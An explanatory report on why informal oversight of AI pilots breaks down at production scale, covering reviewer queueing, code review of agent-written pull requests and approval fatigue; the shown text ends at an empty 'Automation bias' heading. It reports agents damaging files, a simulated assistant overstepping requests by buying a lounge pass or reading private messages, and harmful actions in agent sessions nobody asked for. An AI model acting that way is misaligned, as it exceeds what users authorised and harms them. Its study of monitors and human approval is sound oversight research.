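# Why informal oversight of AI pilots fails at production scale, and which governance structures scale

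## What is informal oversight, and why does it work in a pilot?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Insurers, hospitals and government departments that adopt AI often begin with a small trial, in which a handful of people oversee the system by reading its outputs and discussing the odd ones. This often works, but it tends to stop working once the same system handles every customer's case every day.

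A pilot is a limited trial of an AI system, with few users or cases and its builders close at hand. Production is routine use on real cases at full volume. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies use AI, makes a similar distinction. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) counts a system as a pilot when an agency has deployed it "in a limited test or pilot capacity", and as operational when the agency actively authorises it or uses it in its work. Lighter oversight of pilots is common practice, and it is also federal policy. In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, OMB set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified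 them, though agencies must still let people opt out where possible and apply the safeguards where practicable.

Informal oversight is checking that rests on the judgement and memory of a few people, without fixed criteria, assigned duties or records. Teams that build products on large language models call their version a "vibe check", in which someone tries a few inputs, reads the answers and decides whether they seem right. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) found the practice among the 19 practitioners interviewed. It also cites an earlier study of Microsoft teams in which manual testing made up 76.6% of evaluation effort and 46.5% of respondents said they chose their metrics ad hoc. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running commands or changing records.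 Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 worked without a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known right answers.

Accountability means that an identifiable person answers for what the system does and has the authority to change it. In a pilot nobody needs to write this down, because everyone knows whose project it is. Assurance is evidence that others can inspect, showing that a system and the organisation running it meet stated requirements. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes it as measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the risks, and communicating the result, all against agreed standards, since "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A pilot team may be right that its system is safe and still have no assurance to offer, because only the four people on the team know the reasons.

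### Checking decisions and approving systems

People use "oversight" to mean two things. In decision review, a person checks a single output or action, such as one claim, one scan or one code change. In system approval, a person or committee decides whether the organisation may use the system, and for what.

The OMB memorandum requires both. Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. A reviewer who was not involved in development must look for gaps, and a named individual must sign to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum also mentions automated safety mechanisms that may have to act at once to prevent harm. Decision review is impossible in this case because nobody can approve each activation,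 but the agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

Approving a system and checking its individual decisions are both necessary, and doing one well does not make up for neglecting the other. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that tests measure how an agent behaves under test but leave open whether anyone has enough evidence to deploy, monitor and audit it within a defined scope. Likewise, approving the system does not show whether its decision on a particular claim was right.

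Decision review and system approval can each hold up the work. The load on decision review grows with the number of decisions, while the load on system approval grows with the number of systems and the number of changes to each, because a system may need approval again after an update. OMB calls such an update a "significant modification", one that alters the system or its context so much that earlier evaluations, training or documentation would now mislead people. A firm can have a long backlog in one process and none in the other. In a pilot, the same people usually do both in the same conversation.

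### The claims desk

A hypothetical insurer tests an AI system that decides claims. In the pilot, the system makes 60 decisions a day, and two reviewers check them all. Each reviewer has six hours a day for this, and each case takes five minutes. The 60 cases therefore take five of their twelve combined hours, which leaves seven for things like rereading a strange claim or walking over to talk to the engineer who wrote the system's instructions. The pilot goes well, but in production the system makes 6,000 decisions a day, and the two reviewers can check at most 144.

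### Why a small team's judgement is often good enough

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a list from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues of what an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control of their own faculties (which an exhausted reviewer lacks), and the will to do the job properly. A pilot team tends to have all four without anyone arranging it.

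A pilot has few cases, so its reviewers stay fresh and unhurried. By contrast, Faas and colleagues ran workshops where participants had only 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches based on an understanding of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, such as looking for points it had awarded unjustly.

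Builders start out with that understanding. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. One described a "sense of familiarity" with what the agent gets wrong and what it almost always gets right, which helped them decide how closely to guide it. Others split the work into small pieces so that they could test each result separately. But developers quickly lose this familiarity when they are less involved in the code. One struggled to change even a font size in code the agent had written. The sample is small and consists of heavy users at well-resourced firms, so it represents the average office poorly, but it is a fairly good guide to the sort of person who volunteers for a pilot.

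A pilot team can rely on shared memory instead of written records. If a reviewer at the claims desk sees the system misread a roofing invoice on Monday, she will remember it on Thursday, and by then the engineer may have changed the instructions. TechTarget's *Why enterprise AI initiatives fail without governance*, a trade-press opinion piece, describes small teams that get even their data through personal relationships.

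Even in a pilot, feedback is quick for some tasks and slow for others. Pan and colleagues' interviewees said that a coding agent gets feedback almost at once, because its code either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't. Mistakes by AI agents in insurance may surface only later, as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. So the claims desk learns quickly about the errors its reviewers notice, but may not learn about the ones they miss until the pilot is over.

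Errors in a pilot are also easy to undo. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they deploy to their own employees first, since mistakes there do less harm and an expert is nearby. Some let the agent read data but not change it, or confine it to a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment. Informal oversight can be very close or very light. A developer who builds prototypes told Dhanorkar and colleagues that for a demo it was fine to let the agent "just run wild", while a colleague working on part of a larger system read and approved every line. Light oversight is tolerable as long as somebody can discard the result.

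Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal "vibe checks" are a necessary adaptation to language models, whose outputs are open-ended and vary from one run to the next. They cite a Google team that wanted to know whether AI-generated podcasts were entertaining and found that rating scales could not capture it. The argument is strong for a pilot, where nobody has yet seen the failures and any criteria written on the first day would probably be wrong. It is a weaker reason to stay informal afterwards, and the paper does not use it as one. Its recommendations are meant to help teams move towards systematic evaluation. Many of the practitioners had collected results that they could not use to make improvements, because they could not tell whether the fault lay in the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model.

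### What changes in production

The obvious change is volume, which rises a hundredfold at the claims desk and strains the reviewers first. Several other things change with it.

Cases become more varied in production. Boston University's *Moving Beyond AI Pilots* (2026), an article promoting a degree course, notes that pilots have clean data and a narrow scope. The insurer may have tried its system on burst pipes in one region, but in production the system will also have to handle storm damage, stolen bicycles and forged receipts.

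Informal oversight depends on what particular people remember, and that knowledge is lost when they leave. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States, most of whose AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use. The most common monitoring method was to go back and manually compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports. Interviewees complained that they had no allotted time for this, and one recommendation was to nominate a "clinical champion" to lead the project. That is sensible advice, but oversight that depends on one champion suffers when that person changes jobs.

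The system itself changes too. Pan and colleagues report that a newer model can break a working agent because the team had fitted the prompts and checks to the old model's behaviour, so some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one. Performance can also slip even if the model stays the same. In radiology, a new scanner may reduce performance, as may a shift in how common a disease is, such as during the COVID-19 pandemic.

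Outside vendors separate the reviewers from the people who know the system's weak points. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed-source models. Some radiologists told Chow and colleagues that vendors could not meaningfully monitor their own products or had no clear process to share. This separation can also occur within one company. One developer in the Microsoft interviews used an agent that another team had set up, and did not think their own team could choose the model.

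Finally, agents may act without waiting for approval. In the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Agents have been running for longer, at least in software. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study by the AI company Anthropic in which experienced users of its coding agent approved fewer individual steps, and top users let it work for more than forty minutes at a stretch. Experienced users also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong, so they were still overseeing it, but in a different way. But interrupting requires someone to be watching, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce intermediate actions faster than people can meaningfully review them. At the claims desk, an agent that can issue payments might send one before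 anyone has checked it, whereas a recommendation would wait in a queue.

### Why a successful pilot is weak evidence

A successful pilot shows that a system and a particular group of people, working together, got good results. Informal oversight makes it hard to work out how much each contributed, because nobody recorded the corrections. Suppose the system at the claims desk gets 6 of its 60 decisions wrong and the reviewers catch 5. One bad decision gets through. Now suppose the system gets only 1 wrong and the reviewers catch nothing. Again, one bad decision gets through. If *e* is the system's error rate and *d* is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewers catch, then the share of all decisions that are wrong and get through is

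*e* × (1 − *d*).

The pilot's final figure determines only this product. An insurer that looks only at that figure cannot tell whether it has a good system or a good pair of reviewers, and it is about to keep the system but change the conditions of review.

Economists who study social programmes call the loss of effect when a programme grows a "voltage drop". List (2026) models it for early childhood programmes and shows how naive extrapolation from pilots systematically overestimates a policy's effects. Omar Al-Ubaydli and John List trace the drop to five causes in *Will It Scale?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024): statistical flukes, unrepresentative participants, an unrepresentative situation, harmful effects on people outside the programme, and costs that rise with size. The unrepresentative situation bears most directly on oversight, and staff are a large part of it. When List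 and colleagues opened a preschool in Chicago to test a curriculum, they hired the kind of teachers who would normally apply in that district as well as some excellent ones, because thousands of schools could not all have excellent teachers.

A trial in Kenya shows how much can depend on who runs a programme. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* summarises an experiment that randomly assigned 192 primary schools to receive an extra teacher through a charity, an extra teacher through the government, or none. Test scores rose in the charity's schools but did not change on average in the government's. The charity's schools were more likely to receive a monitoring visit (96% against 85%), and their contract teachers were more often in class (73% against 63%). Closer attention is only one possible explanation, since a teachers' union also fought the government's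 version and weakened the link between effort and pay. A school is also very different from a claims desk. Still, anyone who had seen only the charity's results would have credited the programme with an effect that was partly due to the people running it.

Al-Ubaydli and List recommend including the conditions expected in large-scale use in the first trial. For the insurer, that would mean giving part of the pilot to reviewers who did not help build the system, sending them cases at the pace expected in production, planting some known errors, and recording how many they catch. Al-Ubaydli and List concede that such trials cost more.

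## What happens when AI output outgrows the people who review it?

In the pilot, arriving work takes up 42% of the two claims desk reviewers' available time, a measure called utilisation. In production, the 6,000 daily cases need 500 hours of review, enough to fill the working day of about 84 reviewers. If the insurer asks the original two to review every case, they have 7.2 seconds for each.

An insurer would probably see a hundredfold jump coming, but a smaller rise is easier to miss. The two reviewers run out of time at 144 cases a day, only 2.4 times the pilot's volume, and cases start to pile up before that.

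### Why cases wait before reviewers run out of time

For a single reviewer, queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines) gives the average time that a case waits before its review begins:

mean wait = service time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Service time is the average length of a review, and *u* is utilisation. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and that review lengths follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival and that no case leaves the queue unreviewed.

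With five-minute reviews, the average wait is 5 minutes at 50% utilisation, 45 minutes at 90% and 95 minutes at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% adds about 6% to the work but more than doubles the wait, because cases arrive in bunches and the reviewer needs spare time to clear them. A reviewer at 95% has half as much spare time as one at 90%, and time left unused on a quiet day can't be carried over to a busy one. Above 100%, there is no stable average wait because the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts.

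Real desks differ from these assumptions. If every review took exactly five minutes, the waits would be half as long. Two reviewers who share a queue also keep cases waiting less than one does, because each case can go to whoever is free first. At 90% utilisation, the average wait falls from 45 minutes to about 21. Larger teams shorten the waits further, but they still need more hours than the work takes. By the same calculation, 84 reviewers could run at 99% with an average wait of about seven minutes, but if one were off sick, the other 83 would have 498 hours for 500 hours of work. A storm that sends in a week's claims in one afternoon would also break the assumption of a steady arrival rate.

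### Delay, shorter reviews and skipped cases

Suppose the insurer hires nobody. On the first day of production the two reviewers finish 144 cases and leave 5,856, so the last case in the queue will wait about 41 working days. By the end of the week the backlog is 29,280 cases, or 203 working days. Customers will not put up with this for long, so the reviewers will have to spend less time on each case or let some cases through without review. If *p* is the share of cases that they review and *t* is the time they spend on each, the queue stops growing only when

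*p* × *t* ≤ 7.2 seconds.

Reviewers can cover 2.4% of cases at five minutes each, or 12% at one minute each. The insurer can raise that share by adding reviewers or sending them fewer cases. Otherwise, every overloaded review team ends up with some mix of delays, shorter reviews and skipped cases. That mix can arise without anyone choosing it, because each reviewer clicks a little faster on a busy afternoon.

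If the system gets a tenth of its decisions wrong, as in the worse version of the pilot, it makes 600 wrong decisions a day in production. If reviewers check a random 2.4% of cases for the full five minutes each and still catch five of every six errors in them, they will catch 12 errors and miss the other 588. Shorter reviews would cover more cases but catch a smaller share of the errors in them, even without the decline in attention that comes with repetition.

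### What happened to code review

Software developers have already faced a version of this problem. They submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the shared code. The software that hosts the code logs who commented, approved and merged. AI tools have made writing changes much faster, so researchers can use these logs to test whether output outgrows the people who review it.

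Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams that use the company's software for measuring engineering work. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. From the low-use to the high-use quarters, the median time in review rose by 441%, the median wait for a first review by 157%, and the average pull request size by 51%. Merges with no review from either a person or an AI agent rose by 31.3%.

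The last of these figures, 31.3%, is a relative rise, not the share of pull requests that skipped review, and Faros AI gives no starting level. A rise of that size would bring a share of 2% to 2.6%, or a share of 20% to 26%. The wording also leaves unclear whether Faros AI measured the share of merges without review or the number of them. If it measured the number, part of the rise would come from an overall increase in merges, since merges per developer went up by 16%.

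The review-time figure fits the queueing formula better than it might seem to. If a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time gets 16% more work, they are then busy 93% of the time, and with five-minute reviews the average wait rises from 20 minutes to about 64. Faros AI took its review times from work-tracking tools, which record how long a task sits at the review stage, so the times include hours when nobody is reading the code. The company's explanation is that AI-written code arrives in worse condition and makes reviewers work harder. Queueing and worse code may both contribute, but their effects can't be separated with this data.

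These results should be treated with caution, partly because Faros AI sells tools for finding this kind of bottleneck. Its data are correlational, with no comparison group of teams that held their AI use steady, so a reorganisation or a new product could account for some of the change. It also published only the measures whose correlation with AI use was statistically significant, so measures that stayed flat would not appear. Its claim that firms with mature engineering practices fared no better contradicts a large survey by Google's DORA research programme.

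Data from another vendor, LinearB, suggest that reviewers do not take work in order of arrival. Pearson (2026), in *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down*, reports that AI-generated pull requests wait more than 16 hours on average for a reviewer, against about 200 minutes for requests written without AI. Once a review starts, it takes less time for the AI-generated ones (194 minutes against 252), even though AI-assisted requests tend to be about two and a half times as large. Pearson interprets this as superficial checking, which is plausible, but the records measure only how long reviews took, not how careful they were. Developers can also leave a code change unmerged, whereas an insurer's claims desk has to decide every claim. Only 33% of the AI-generated requests were merged within 30 days, against 85% of the unassisted ones.

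### One company with a target to double its output

The best evidence on how the three outcomes combine comes from a single firm. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal for each engineer to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's private records, which covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

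By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, even though these figures imply that people were reviewing about 2.4 times as many requests as before. Unlike the figure from Faros AI, these percentages are true shares.

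Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a written comment. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if each person had time for a fixed number of proper reviews and approved the rest without one. It does not prove that reviewers stopped looking, because a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

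Review delays grew much less at this company than in the Faros AI data. After a developer started using AI, the average review time for their requests rose by roughly a tenth. The increase may have been small because the company's target counted merged requests, which gave everybody an incentive to get them through review quickly. The company also handed much of the reviewing to software, which may have helped. The share of requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound on what an average firm would see.

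Developers elsewhere describe the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and a survey of 2,590 more in the summer of 2026. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Among survey respondents who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before, and 22% found it easier. Reviews that were less thorough than respondents wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%.

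Nineteen percent of respondents said that requests they had wanted to review were now merged without them more often, while 14% said this happened less often, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers at this company noticed shorter reviews and a heavier load more than they noticed missed reviews, although a reviewer may never learn about a request that somebody else merged. About 9% of the people invited took part, and those who felt overworked may have been more likely to respond.

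Most of the survey's respondents thought AI had made their reviews better and faster. But those who used AI to review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because the most overloaded developers had turned to it.

### How often people review code written by agents

Most of the developers in these studies used AI as a tool, but an agent can also write an entire pull request. Several research teams have examined such pull requests on GitHub, and their results look contradictory.

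In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review, by people or AI, for 61.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in AIDev, a public dataset. Another 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, so 84% had no recorded human involvement. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) misquotes the 61.4% as the share without recorded human review.

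People's code often goes unreviewed too, so a high no-review rate for agents' code doesn't by itself show that oversight has collapsed. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found no review for 28.9% of the agents' requests and 34.5% of the people's, and some visible human involvement in about 30% of each. Across all projects, the agents' no-review rate was more than twice as high, so the rate depends heavily on the project. The reviews did differ in content, with instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing check, making up about a quarter of people's comments on agents' requests but under 2% on requests written by people.

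*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) examines who merged the same 33,596 pull requests. Submitters merged their own requests in 77.5% of the merged agent-written cases, compared with 57.6% of the merged human-written ones. Self-merging does not by itself show a lack of oversight, because it is common for human-written requests too, and a colleague may approve a change before the submitter merges it.

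*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap. Among merged requests that people had opened from their own accounts after working with an agent, 79% had no comment or review from anybody else, compared with 19.8% of requests written without an agent in the same projects. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) applied a similar test to agent-written requests from June and July 2025 and found 79% in one dataset and 49% in another.

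Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) reported a more reassuring result in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They collected the full history of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In the average project, 34.5% of merged agent-written requests had no human review, compared with 30.5% of human-written ones.

| Study | Requests counted | What counted as unreviewed | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
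| Duma and colleagues, all projects | Merged or not | No recorded review by a person or an AI | 61.4% | no figure |
| Duma and colleagues, shared projects | Merged or not | No recorded review by a person or an AI | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged, opened from a person's account | No comment or review by another person | 79.0% | 19.8% |
| Soualhi and Suleiman, two datasets | Merged, mid-2025 | No comment or review by another person | 79.3% and 49.0% | no figure |
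| Agarwal and colleagues, project average | Merged | No human review, even by the author | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, all requests together | Merged, February 2026 | No human review, even by the author | about 12% | about 14% |

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the spread comes from whether the developer who told the agent to write the code counts as a reviewer or as the author. Gao and colleagues found that when an agent's own account opened the request, so that the developer counted as a reviewer, fewer than 2% of merged requests lacked a comment or review from a person. When the request went out under the developer's name, the developer counted as the author, and the share without review was 79%.

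The data from Agarwal and colleagues can be read in both ways. In the average project, the developer behind the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written requests, and somebody else took part in 25.4%. For human-written requests, somebody else took part in 48%. If the developer counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agent-written requests had independent review, well above the rate for human-written ones. Otherwise the figure is 25.4%, about half the human rate. The lower figure is more useful for oversight because the developer, who may read the code carefully, also chose the task, wants it finished, and is badly placed to spot a mistake in their own instructions.

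The studies also differ in how they count silent approvals. Duma and colleagues treated every request without comments as unreviewed, because their data didn't distinguish a silent approval from no review. The researchers who studied the company with the doubling target could see silent approvals and counted them as reviews. If they had counted only reviews with a written comment, they would have reported that human review fell from about 39% to 21%, instead of from 89% to 68%.

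Averages can also mislead when small projects count as much as large ones, as they did in Agarwal and colleagues' main comparison. Suppose a large project merges 1,000 requests and leaves 10% unreviewed, while a hobbyist merges 10 and reviews none. The average unreviewed rate for the two projects is 55%, but only 11% of all the requests went unreviewed. Agarwal and colleagues included projects with as few as ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark). Some of these probably have one maintainer and nobody else to review the code, which would help explain why even human-written code so often went without review.

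OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 requests that Yoshioka and colleagues and Duma's team used, and it accounted for 90% of the unreviewed merges in the larger of the two datasets that Soualhi and Suleiman examined. Results for "agents" in these papers therefore mostly describe people who used Codex in mid-2025, soon after its release.

Human review of agent-written requests has since become more common. In Agarwal and colleagues' pooled data, the share of merged agent-written requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for requests written by people. Over roughly the same months, the median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours for agents' requests, and from about five hours to eight for people's. These projects were reviewing more and waiting longer, as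 expected from the arithmetic, although changes in the mix of agents and users could also have contributed.

Projects that merged some requests without review were selective about which ones. For agents' requests, the rate of merging without review was 69% for changes to tests but 25% for bug fixes. An overloaded team is better off skipping review of changes it thinks are harmless than of whatever arrives when reviewers are short of time.

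One comparison suggests that a real gap in review rates existed in 2025, whatever the definition. Soualhi and Suleiman looked only at contributors with no formal standing in the project, who could not approve their own work. Maintainers reviewed 82.7% of these contributors' requests when a person had written the code and 63.6% when an agent had. The gap persisted after the researchers allowed for the size of the change and the popularity of the project.

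### Whether more errors got through

The evidence is mixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged requests for 30 days and found that a later change had to repair 3.7% of agent-written requests and 2.3% of human-written ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing repair were 1.62 times as high for agent-written requests. The researchers did not test whether the unreviewed requests were the ones that needed repair. Faros AI found that incidents per pull request more than tripled as AI use rose, but this finding has the same weaknesses as the company's other figures.

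At the company with the doubling target, by contrast, He and colleagues found that the rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat while human review declined. Automated review expanded at the same time and may have caught some of the problems that people no longer looked for. These rates also include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. People often notice faulty code because it crashes, but a customer whose claim the system wrongly refuses may never appeal.

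## Do people who approve each AI action notice the bad ones?

The insurer could hire the 84 reviewers it needs to check every case, but how well they protect customers depends on how many errors they catch. The calculations so far assume a generous five in six. Psychologists have studied people who monitor machines since at least 1950. Their experiments give several reasons to expect reviewers to catch fewer errors in production, and hiring more people would address few of them.

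### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic ran the most direct test on AI agents. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, decides what may run. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment Anthropic used to justify the change.

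Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did equally well in long sessions.

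In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, while in only 6 cases the tester blocked one that the classifier had allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943, 6 more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe to break. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The drop from 17% to 5% is also weaker evidence because Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position. If it did not, the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Still, even if testers had caught three times as many dangerous commands,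 they would have approved about six in ten.

In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests for approval do not lead to safe behaviour. He also pointed out that the classifier had missed 11% of the commands.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

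### What a high approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The company takes the 97% figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex, although it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe commands. If nearly all prompts are safe, a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all of them.

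Suppose the insurer has improved its system so that only 1% of the 6,000 daily decisions are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of those 60 errors let 12 through a day, while reviewers who catch 13.6% let through about 52. The 13.6% rate comes from Anthropic's testers and is only illustrative, since a claims reviewer with five minutes and a full file might do much better than someone glancing at a command. If neither group rejects any correct decisions, the first approves 99.2% of cases and the second 99.9%. A manager who looked only at approval rates would struggle to tell a working check from a nominal review, which is recorded as done but has little chance of changing the outcome. Planted errors reveal the difference because somebody knows the right answer in advance.

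Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The rate was 61% among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67% among the rest, which is not a reliable difference. A manager can't assume that someone who reads code closely also reads permission requests closely. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

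Developers who knew about the risks were no more careful either. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more freely.

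### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests. Doctors experienced a version of it long before coding agents existed, with prescribing software that warns them about drug allergies and interactions. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, reports that doctors override more than 90% of allergy alerts in current systems. At two large academic medical centres, the override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. These figures have the same weakness as Anthropic's 97%, because many of the alerts are too unspecific to deserve a response.

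Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, describe two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may be overloaded with work and useless alerts, or they may become desensitised to an alert they see repeatedly. An insurer that hired more reviewers would relieve overload, but each reviewer would still see similar cases all day and could still become desensitised. Both the number of alerts and their repetition seem to matter. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit, and by 10% when the number of repeated alerts rose by 5%.

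Software practitioners may also approve actions because they have a deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how they make permission decisions, warns tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get work done.

Some users stop answering approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains. Closer attention would not have helped much in those cases, because the prompt showed the command but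 not its effect on the files.

### Rare errors

Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue cannot explain most of their misses. The dangerous commands were also rare, and people are worse at catching rare problems than common ones.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about a classic paper on automation, quotes this conclusion from the paper, which based it on vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950. Later experiments showed that people miss rare targets even when they must respond to every image. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold.

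Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect on experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, but the radiologists presumably had less reason to try hard there because no patient's care was at stake.

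Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The increase in evidence demanded was larger when people were told after each trial whether they were right, probably because this kept reminding them that there was usually nothing to find. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), based on an experiment with 60 people, instead attributed most misses to drifting attention.

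Unlike Anthropic's, two other tests of AI approval included many bad actions. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) draws on 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

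| Test | How common the bad items were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory | 50% | 88% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| Wauters, browser game | about 34% | about 66% |
| Evans and colleagues, clinic | about 1% | 70% |
| Anthropic | one per session | 13.6% |

These tests differed in more than how rare the errors were. Wauters's players knew they were looking for threats. Some of Yan's participants may have welcomed the extra help, since 88% of those who approved every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The clinic's result is encouraging for the insurer because it shows that trained people doing serious work can catch most errors even when errors are rare. But conditions at the claims desk would still be difficult, because with 84 reviewers and an error rate of 1%, each reviewer would see only about seven wrong decisions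 in two working weeks.

### Automation bias

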